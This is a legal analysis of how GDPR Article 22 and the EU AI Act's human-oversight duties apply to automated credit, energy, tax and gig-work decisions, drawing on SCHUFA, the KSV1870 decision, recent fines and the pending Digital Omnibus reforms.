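# Individual rights to human review and system-level duties of human oversight in EU law

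## The two laws and the question between them

Banks, employers and public authorities in the European Union use software to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that staff then approve. Two EU laws contain rules for keeping human judgment in these decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a claim against the organisation that makes a decision about them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them. These duties apply even if nobody complains.

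A person applies online to a bank for a loan of €10,000. Software scores the application from income, existing debts and payment history. The score falls below the bank's threshold, and the applicant receives a refusal within a minute, before any employee has read the application. Can the applicant get someone at the bank to review the decision? And does the bank still have people who could judge such an application sensibly without a score?

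One bank may have a complaints desk where an employee reopens the file, but that employee may have joined after the bank adopted the software and may never have decided a loan without it. Another bank may employ excellent credit officers while the applicant has no legal means of getting any of them to review the file. Whether an applicant can get a human review is therefore a separate question from whether the bank has people able to judge a loan themselves, and a law that secures the review may do little to secure that ability.

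### The GDPR

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) protects people when others process their personal data and keeps such data moving freely between member states. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whom the law calls the data subject. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with the data, from collecting to erasing them. The controller is whoever decides why and how the data are processed. In the loan case, the applicant is the data subject and the bank is a controller. The controller has the GDPR's main duties and owes many of them directly to the data subject.

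One of those duties concerns automated decisions. Article 22 gives the data subject a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one that has legal or similarly significant effects and in which no person has a real part. The EU Court of Justice read the article broadly in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Article 22 has exceptions, but a controller that relies on a contract or on the data subject's explicit consent must still offer human intervention, meaning that a person reconsiders the individual decision if the data subject asks.

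If the bank refuses to reconsider, the applicant can complain to a supervisory authority, the independent data protection regulator that each member state must have. If the authority reports no progress or outcome within three months, the applicant can go to court. The applicant can also sue the bank directly, normally in the courts of their own country, and claim compensation for financial or non-financial damage. A non-profit association can bring the complaint on the applicant's behalf, and member states may allow such associations to act without a mandate from anyone affected. The authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching data subjects' rights. Most of these routes begin with someone who believes that an organisation has mishandled data about them.

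### The AI Act

The AI Act has a more commercial starting point. Under Article 1, its purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

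If the bank bought its scoring software from a specialist company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the software itself and runs it under its own name, it is both. The roles can shift after a sale. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a training text on an EU website, gives the example of an online marketplace that buys a customer-service chatbot and turns it into a tool for mediating disputes between buyers and sellers. This mediation is a high-risk use that the supplier did not foresee, so the marketplace takes on the provider's duties for that use.

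Those duties are heaviest for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk in its own right, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Lawyers call these stand-alone systems. AI built into products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices and toys, is also high-risk if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the category if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions, but must document its assessment before marketing the system.

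Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. In most cases the provider does this assessment itself. The *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* notes that a company selling credit-scoring software needs no outside certifier, though it may hire one to reassure customers. Once the system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, demand corrections, order a recall and impose fines. For AI in regulated financial services, that authority is the financial regulator, so the applicant's bank could answer to one body for its use of data and to another for its use of the scoring system.

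### A rights law and a product-safety law

Lawyers describe the GDPR as a rights law and the AI Act as a product-safety law. A rights law gives a person a claim against an organisation. If the organisation does not honour it, the person can go to an authority or a court and obtain an individual remedy, such as a fresh decision or compensation. Under a product-safety law, the maker must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and an authority can order it off the market later if it turns out to be dangerous. Lift regulation, for example, makes passengers safer, though few of them have ever had a claim to bring under it.

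The AI Act has a short section on remedies, including a right to complain to the market surveillance authority and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. That section does not entitle the loan applicant to have a person decide again. The applicant would need an individual review right, which is a person's legal claim to have a human take part in, or reconsider, a decision about them. Most of the AI Act's provisions are system-level duties, which are obligations about how an organisation builds, staffs or monitors a system. The organisation owes these duties whether or not anyone complains.

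The GDPR also obliges controllers to build safeguards into their processing from the start, whether or not anyone requests them, and the *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* warns against overestimating the difference between the two laws. The GDPR is more demanding in one respect. The AI Act's obligations on providers deal mostly with technical risks, whereas a controller under the GDPR must also take organisational measures, such as limiting how many people can operate a system. A bank can therefore buy scoring software that fully meets the AI Act's design requirements and still break data protection law in how it uses the software.

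The bank's second problem, that its staff may no longer be able to judge a loan, is an example of cumulative loss of judgment. This means that over many delegated decisions, people lose some of their ability, opportunity or authority to decide such matters themselves. One might expect system-level duties to address this problem where individual review rights do not, because each refusal may be defensible and leave no applicant with a grievance, while a duty about staffing and monitoring covers all the bank's decisions.

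### Who owes the duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, titled "Human oversight", sets a design requirement that providers of high-risk systems have to meet. It is commonly misread as an instruction to banks and other users to supervise their software. Human oversight is the Act's term for people understanding, monitoring and, where needed, overriding a system while it is in use. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is that high-risk systems "shall be designed and developed" so that people can oversee them effectively. The article is in the part of the Act that sets requirements for the systems themselves, before the part on what providers and deployers must do. Similarly, under the passage of the preamble that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 73*, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before the system reaches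 the market.

The mistake is understandable, since Article 14 lets the provider leave some of those measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer's own duties, however, are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves them free to organise their own resources for the purpose.

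Which article applies determines who is at fault. Suppose the scoring software has a well-designed screen for setting a score aside, but the bank assigns oversight to a junior employee who has no permission to use it. The provider may have done everything Article 14 requires, but the bank has breached Article 26. If instead the software offers no way to disregard a score, the provider is at fault for the design, however capable the bank's staff are.

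### What applies now and what applies later

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the bank's scoring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for systems built into regulated products, which had always had a later deadline, to 2 August 2028. Articles 14 and 26 are both among the postponed rules.

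The lawmakers' stated reason for the delay was that technical standards, which give providers a practical way to show that they comply, were not ready, and neither were many national authorities. The European Commission had proposed a more flexible delay. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are late again.

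Even in December 2027, the duties will not apply to every scoring system. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council made this exemption depend on the type and model, so once a provider has lawfully marketed one unit, it can keep selling units of the same unchanged model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. A private bank that keeps an older model in service could therefore remain outside Article 26, including its duty to have competent people oversee the software, for as long as the design stays the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would cover an employment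 office that uses an old system to rank jobseekers.

One rule about staff already applies. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has governed AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure sufficient literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendment requires them only to take measures that support its development, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission had wanted to drop the obligation on companies, and Cuatrecasas credits Parliament with keeping it in this weaker form. Until the high-risk duties begin, this is about as close as the AI Act comes to regulating the competence of the people who work with the bank's scoring software.

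The delay does not affect the GDPR. The amended AI Act states that it leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions on the use of personal data for bias correction and for supervised testing. A separate proposal, also known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that negotiations with the Parliament would follow. The proposal is not yet law, so an applicant whom a bank refuses in December 2026 and who wants a human to review the decision has to rely on Article 22 as adopted in 2016.

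## Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

### The text of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives a data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict how reliable they are or how well they will do at work. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or obligations, as the cancellation of a contract does. Refusing a loan does not change the applicant's rights but may affect the applicant just as much. Recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which closely matches the bank's refusal of the €10,000 loan.

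The second paragraph lifts the rule in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract between the data subject and a controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable safeguards.
- The data subject has explicitly consented.

The bank would probably rely on the first exception, since the applicant asked it for a contract. It would then have to show that the automated decision was necessary, which could be difficult for a bank whose staff decided such loans a few years ago.

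Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not mention decisions that a law authorises, but the EU Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that the authorising law must itself provide the same three safeguards. The preamble also lists an explanation of the decision as a safeguard, but the article does not.

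The fourth paragraph limits the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Even where one of the exceptions applies, the controller may base the decision on such data only if suitable safeguards are in place and either the data subject has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A bank may need an automated decision to conclude a loan contract, but that need alone does not allow it to use an applicant's medical history in the score.

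Before the GDPR, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It named creditworthiness and performance at work as examples of what such processing might evaluate. It allowed an automated decision about a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were safeguards such as a chance to put their point of view. Because a directive works through national legislation, the protection depended on each country's statute. The GDPR made the rule directly applicable, added the exception for explicit consent and explicitly mentioned human intervention.

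### How the SCHUFA case arose

Neither text specifies what happens when one company calculates a score and another uses it to refuse a contract. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled on this situation on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21.

SCHUFA sells lenders and other businesses forecasts of how consumers will behave, such as whether they will repay a loan. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong.

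SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions about contracts. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

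The Wiesbaden court suspected that SCHUFA's answer left people in OQ's position without protection. In October 2021 it asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The CJEU answers such questions by interpreting EU law, and the national court then decides the case.

### The three conditions

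The CJEU held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court observed that Article 22 covers acts with legal effects and acts that otherwise significantly affect a person, and that under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the term is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability that they will meet future payments.

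The Court dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's activity was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described the calculation as automated. Because the Court had identified the score as the decision, the condition was met if software produced the score, whether or not anybody at the bank later read the file.

Before the SCHUFA ruling, a lender could place an employee between the score and the refusal and argue that the process as a whole was no longer solely automated. The lender's own refusal may still fall outside Article 22 if the employee has a real part in it. But if the employee nearly always follows the score, the credit agency's calculation remains a solely automated decision, for which the agency needs an exception.

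On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings on lending practice. When a consumer applies for a bank loan, an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The score therefore plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit and affects the applicant at least significantly.

The Court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would allow circumvention of Article 22. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, the agency would not have to meet one of the Article's exceptions or provide its safeguards, even though the agency's calculation largely settled the outcome. The applicant could not obtain information about the logic of the decision from the agency, because the agency would not have made a decision, or from the bank, because a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived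 at the score. OQ had already been unable to get this information from the agency, because SCHUFA refused to disclose its factors.

The Court could have closed that gap more narrowly by holding the bank responsible for the whole process and requiring it to obtain the information from the agency. That would have helped applicants whom a bank refuses automatically. It would have done less for applicants at a bank where an employee signs each refusal after a glance at the score, because that bank could argue that its decisions were not solely automated. The broad reading covers both groups, but it makes the agency's obligations depend on how heavily the bank relies on the score.

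### A prohibition that nobody has to invoke

The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle and said that it can be infringed even if the data subject does not invoke it. The article's use of the word "right" suggests instead something a person must exercise, like the right to see one's data.

Under the prohibition, a bank needs an exception before its software refuses the first applicant, and a supervisory authority can intervene even if no applicant has complained. If data subjects had to invoke the right, the bank could automate all its refusals and wait to see who objected. Human intervention, by contrast, does depend on a request. Article 22 therefore combines a rule about the whole practice with a remedy for individuals. A bank that answers every request for review may still be breaking the prohibition if no exception covers its automated refusals.

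After the ruling, SCHUFA needed an exception. It had no contract with OQ, and the Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act could serve as an authorising law. Section 31 permits companies to use scores if, among other things, the calculation follows a scientifically recognised method and does not rest exclusively on address data. The court had serious doubts about the provision because it regulates the use of scores but does not cover their creation.

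The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was compatible with EU law. If it was not, the CJEU said, SCHUFA was acting without a legal basis and automatically in breach of the prohibition. The CJEU also held that a national law authorising scoring must respect the GDPR's general principles and cannot fix in advance the result of weighing a company's interests against those of the person scored. The German government's first attempt to replace section 31, a 2024 bill with a new section on scoring, lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early in 2025.

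### How strongly must a lender draw on the score?

The Court gave no threshold for "draws strongly". Its reasoning also uses "determining role", which sounds more demanding. In German, the language of the case, the contract must depend *maßgeblich* on the score, which can mean "substantially" or "decisively". The only factual benchmark is the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

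Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a month from people whose scores fall below its threshold and refuses 950 of them (95%). These facts closely resemble those in SCHUFA. The bank still lends to 50 low-scoring applicants, but "almost all" allows some exceptions, so the agency's score is very probably a decision under Article 22.

If the bank refuses 700, the benchmark is no longer enough to answer the question, which now depends on how the other 300 got their loans. Credit officers may have read all 1,000 files and found a good reason to lend in 300 of them, such as a guarantor or a new job, in which case the score looks like one consideration among several. Or the bank's system may approve existing customers whatever their score and refuse everybody else. The score then decided all 700 refusals, and a new customer with a low score had no chance of a loan.

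Even when the bank refuses only 40% of applicants with a low score, the score can be decisive for those it refuses. The bank may have a second, lower cutoff below which its software refuses automatically, while staff consider everyone between the two. If all 400 refused applicants fell below the lower cutoff, the score was decisive for each of them, regardless of the 600 people who got loans. Article 22 protects the individual data subject, so it makes more sense to ask how the bank treats people in that individual's position than to average over everyone with a low score. The judgment does not address this, but a court that looked only at the average would let a lender obscure its automatic refusals by having staff review a larger group of easier cases.

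A high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants does not prove that the bank relied on the score, because a good score and a careful credit officer will often reject the same people. If a bank refuses 70% of these applicants and its officers would have refused 65% without seeing a score, the score probably changed little. If they would have refused only 20%, it changed a great deal. To find out, the bank would have to let officers decide some applications without the score and compare the results. A bank that has stopped making such decisions will not have the figures.

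### What a credit agency can know about its clients

The test is harder still for the agency, which has to apply it from outside the lender. An agency may send the same person's score to two lenders. The first lender's software refuses everyone below a cutoff, while the second lender gives the score to an officer who reads the whole file and often departs from the score. Under the Court's test, the agency has made an automated decision in the first case and supplied information in the second, although it did the same calculation.

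An agency could require its clients by contract to declare whether they refuse applicants automatically and at what cutoff, and to let it check. It has little commercial reason to ask, since knowing its clients' cutoffs would mean knowing that it needs an exception. But the GDPR's principle of accountability, which the CJEU recalled in the judgment, requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it processes data lawfully. An agency that cannot say what its clients do with a score will struggle to demonstrate that Article 22 does not apply. The finding in SCHUFA also concerned what banks generally do with low scores, so evidence of common practice may count against an agency even where it knows nothing about a particular client.

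The CJEU ruled on credit agencies again in February 2025, in a case that began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the operator relied on an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though the customer's credit score was good. The ruling mainly concerns the information a person can demand about such a decision. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an Austrian court then applied the ruling to an agency that denied making automated decisions. The Austrian court held that calculating a score is an automated decision when third parties rely on it substantially for their contracts.

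### The Austrian decision on KSV1870

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), gave the fullest application of SCHUFA to a particular refusal in a decision of 25 September 2025. The complainant had hired a service firm to arrange electricity and gas contracts. On 17 October 2023 the firm applied to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. Within about a minute the complainant received an email welcoming them as a customer and then a second rejecting them because of their credit rating.

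The supplier's system had requested a RiskIndicator from KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. A higher figure means a higher risk, and according to the complaint, the figure was 403. A later letter from the supplier suggested that its system automatically refused anyone at 400 or above, so the authority did not need to decide how much reliance on the figure is enough.

The supplier admitted that its process was automated, and the authority noted that no person could have checked the application, queried a database, decided and written an email in one minute. The supplier argued that the refusal had no significant effect because the complainant had found another supplier. The authority disagreed, because the other contract was less favourable, the complainant had spent time and money finding it, and household energy is a basic need. It also considered cancelling a contract a minute after concluding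 it to be a legal effect.

KSV1870 argued that it had only provided a figure and had no say in what the supplier did with it. In its privacy notice, it likewise told consumers that the business partner alone made the assessment. The authority rejected this argument on the basis of SCHUFA, because the RiskIndicator was a decisive criterion for the refusal and perhaps the only one. The ruling applied even though the CJEU gave it some weeks after the refusal, because the Court's interpretation also covers earlier events unless the Court limits its effect in time, which it had not done.

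Both companies had therefore made a solely automated decision, and each needed an exception. The authority accepted that the supplier's decision was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month and had good reason to check whether new customers could pay. The authority calculated that, at 6,000 applications a month and 30 minutes each, manual checks would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 18 full-time employees, which it considered economically unreasonable. It also considered prepayment as an alternative to credit checks but thought this would make the supplier less competitive.

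This is a generous reading of "necessary". The calculation assumes that staff would have to check every application, but the supplier could have let its software accept customers and asked staff to read only the applications the software was about to refuse. The authority did not estimate the cost of this alternative. Its approach also makes the exception easier for larger businesses to obtain. On the same assumptions, a supplier with 300 applications a month would need about one employee and have a much weaker claim, even though its customers face the same kind of refusal.

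KSV1870, which supplied the score, had broken Article 22, although the company that turned the complainant away had complied with it. KSV1870 had no contract with the complainant and never intended to have one. The complainant had not consented, and the authority found nothing in Austrian trade law that authorised automated decisions by credit agencies.

The English text of the contract exception might have given KSV1870 a better argument. It refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", which could include the supplier's contract even when the agency is the controller relying on the exception. The German text, which the authority applied, refers to a contract with *the* controller. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so the CJEU may need to settle the point. If agencies could use the exception, they would also have to offer human intervention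 on the score itself.

The case gives some idea of what human review can achieve at each stage. KSV1870 says it checked the score manually and set a better one after the complainant threatened to sue over incorrect data. The supplier offered a contract on different terms on 10 January 2024, almost three months after the refusal, but by then the complainant had signed with a competitor. The authority found that the supplier had respected the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, and rejected the complainant's argument that these rights should be available before a refusal. Article 22 sets no deadline of its own for a review, and a delay can matter a great deal to someone who needs electricity.

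The authority prohibited KSV1870 from using the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without the complainant's consent. The order formally protects only the complainant, but the reasoning would apply to anyone whom a client refuses because of the RiskIndicator. KSV1870 had four weeks to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, and an appeal would normally suspend the order. The authority also found that both companies had failed to inform the complainant properly about the automated decision.

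### The Hamburg fine

Five days later, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. The company improved its procedures and accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated.

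The commissioner fined the company for what it failed to tell customers after refusing them, but did not say in the announcement that the automated refusals were themselves unlawful. A lender that explains its refusals well could therefore go on automating them if an exception applies.

datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* treats the Austrian and Hamburg decisions as evidence that automated credit decisions have become an enforcement priority. They also show how much depends on people who ask questions. The Austrian complainant had the help of noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings data protection cases. As datenschutz notizen reports, noyb has also coordinated requests for data by 2,440 people to another credit agency, CRIF, and evaluated more than 40,000 records of queries about them. Evidence on that scale could begin to show how widely businesses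 use an agency's scores. The prohibition applies without a complaint, but an authority still needs some way of learning what happens between an agency and its clients.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on data law, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22's prohibition as a conditional permission. A controller could base a significant decision solely on automated processing only if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the data subject's explicit consent. The current rule forbids such decisions except in the same three cases, so both versions permit the same conduct. The new wording might still affect interpretation, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may be less strict with the conditions of a permission.

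The Commission's other, more substantial change would apply the contract exception even if the controller could have taken the decision without full automation. Recital 38 of the proposal explains that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take. If this had been the law in Austria, the authority would not have needed to calculate how many employees the energy supplier would have to hire. A bank could automate its credit refusals even if it had a full department of credit officers.

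The argument for the change is that it would give lenders legal certainty. Today a lender must persuade an authority that automation is "necessary", which can mean several things. If it means that no human could do the job, almost no lender qualifies, because people decided on loans long before software did. If it means that employing people would be unreasonably expensive, as the Austrian authority assumed, the answer depends on volumes, wages and how long a proper check takes. A lender cannot easily predict how an authority will calculate this, and authorities in different countries may calculate it differently. The amendment would settle the question, and the applicant would still have the right to human intervention after the decision.

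Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes a related complaint about the Council's handling of the whole GDPR reform. It argues that by trimming the binding text and expanding the recitals, the Council leaves more to regulators whose strict interpretations created the need for reform. Lenders who want certainty have reason to prefer a clear rule in Article 22 to a helpful recital.

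One argument against the change is that the necessity requirement keeps the contract exception from covering most of the decisions the rule is meant to restrict. Most significant automated decisions by businesses concern a contract, such as a loan, a job or an insurance policy. If a business could use the exception even when a person could have made the decision, it would have much less to prove before automating, and protection would depend more on the review that a refused applicant has to request. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and describes the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

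The objection seems stronger than the case for certainty, because lawmakers could provide certainty less drastically. For example, they could define when the cost of human decisions becomes unreasonable, or require staff to check only refusals. The amendment also would not obviously solve the problem that SCHUFA created for credit agencies. An agency with no contract of its own would still depend on the disputed wording of the exception, on consent or on an authorising law.

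The member states soon moved away from the Commission's text. The Council presidency circulated a compromise dated 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. The draft was revised several times before the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October, so EDRi's assessment cannot establish what the final version contains. In summarising the mandate's main changes to the GDPR, White mentions new rules on pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training but no change to Article 22, which is consistent with the changes to that article having been dropped in February.

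Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the ambassadors had considered a compromise on 7 October without adopting it. The agreed text, document 14756/26, runs to 179 pages. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment, so the vote is weak evidence of where these governments stand on automated decisions.

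The European Parliament has not adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the joint draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier civil liberties draft proposed. Members can still change the joint draft, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the file. Noyb classed 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party group as weakening privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

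## When a person's part in a decision counts as human involvement

A bank can keep its loan refusals outside Article 22 by giving an employee a real part in each one. Alternatively, it can let software refuse applicants under one of the article's exceptions and have an employee reconsider the refusals that applicants contest. The employee may read the same loan file in either case, but Article 22 applies only in the second.

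At the first bank, the employee takes part before the decision is made. This is human involvement, so the decision is not solely automated. The bank needs no exception, and Article 22 gives the applicant no right to a review. At the second bank, the decision is solely automated, so the bank owes the applicant human intervention under Article 22(3). Even a careful review afterwards does not take the original refusal outside Article 22.

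Either bank may also employ someone to monitor the scoring software as a whole. This is human oversight, but it does not by itself mean that anyone considered a particular loan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, points out that an organisation whose software allows for oversight may still breach Article 22 if it does not arrange for anyone to carry out that oversight.

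Regulators do not always distinguish between these terms. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, uses "human intervention" for a person's part both before and after a decision.

### How early the person must step in

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave its most precise answer on timing in an opinion on tax returns, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Software may already have reached a conclusion about someone when an official sees the file, but the official must step in before that conclusion has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and must still be able to prevent or change those effects.

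In the Dutch system, software selects some tax returns for a manual check. If an official then examines the return properly, the resulting tax assessment is not solely automated. But if the software also stores the risk flag or shares it for other purposes, this will often have a significant effect of its own, which no official has considered. A single tax return can therefore lead to one decision with human involvement and another without it.

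In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the tax administration for a plan. One condition was that selecting someone as a risk may have significant effects only after meaningful human involvement. The tax administration had been unable to show that such involvement always followed a selection.

### The authorities' test

The GDPR does not specify how much a person must do for a decision to count as having human involvement. The main test comes from WP251, guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work together, later endorsed them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators and lawyers rely on them heavily.

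Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The controller must ensure that this oversight is meaningful, not just a token gesture. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, that does not count as human involvement. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) repeats this test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* and adds that the person must participate actively. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) notes that the same standard applies to a review after the decision. That reviewer must also consider anything the data subject has added.

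The Dutch authority published a consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and the final guidance in July. One of the draft's examples shows how these conditions apply in an office. Monitoring software flags an employee to a manager as underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system. The manager may have formal authority over the decision and still be unable to use it.

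An employer can also take that authority away through its instructions to staff. The draft describes an insurance intermediary that tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Staff under such an instruction may read every claim carefully but not be free to act on what they find.

Relevant data may include facts that the software does not have. An algorithm might flag a blank address field as suspicious when the field is blank because the person has a protected address. The Dutch authority warns that a decision may still be solely automated if employees are not free to take such facts into account. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated*, the final guidance also requires employees to consider information beyond the algorithm's inputs.

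The Board has recently concentrated on other parts of Article 22. In September 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* accepted that an online platform may make a "decision" by showing someone particular content, notably if this can have serious consequences. The Board and the European Commission are also preparing guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. IAPP's *A sneak peek into upcoming guidelines on GDPR AI Act interplay* reported in 2026 that a final version might be ready by the end of that year.

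### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Drivers wanted to know how the companies' software had reached decisions about them. If those decisions were solely automated, the companies owed the drivers meaningful information about the logic involved.

Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It said that employees on its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human involvement therefore has to explain what its employees did. This burden is sensible, since a driver cannot see what Uber's risk team does.

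The judgments also dealt with the effects on drivers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the cases as examples of decisions that significantly affect people, because the software influenced how much work drivers received, or because the companies made serious allegations that could lead to a driver losing a taxi licence. It was also relevant that drivers faced a series of decisions that each affected their income. A deduction that looks minor on its own can matter more if the software keeps making similar ones.

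On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for its treatment of drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped these practices and appealed against the fine.

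The timing of human review mattered in this case too. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. A driver whose account reopens after a week has still lost that week's income from Uber.

### The Austrian jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed software to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work. The estimate placed the jobseeker in one of three groups, and the group affected the support offered. An AMS counsellor could change the group. The data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban later that year because counsellors had the final say.

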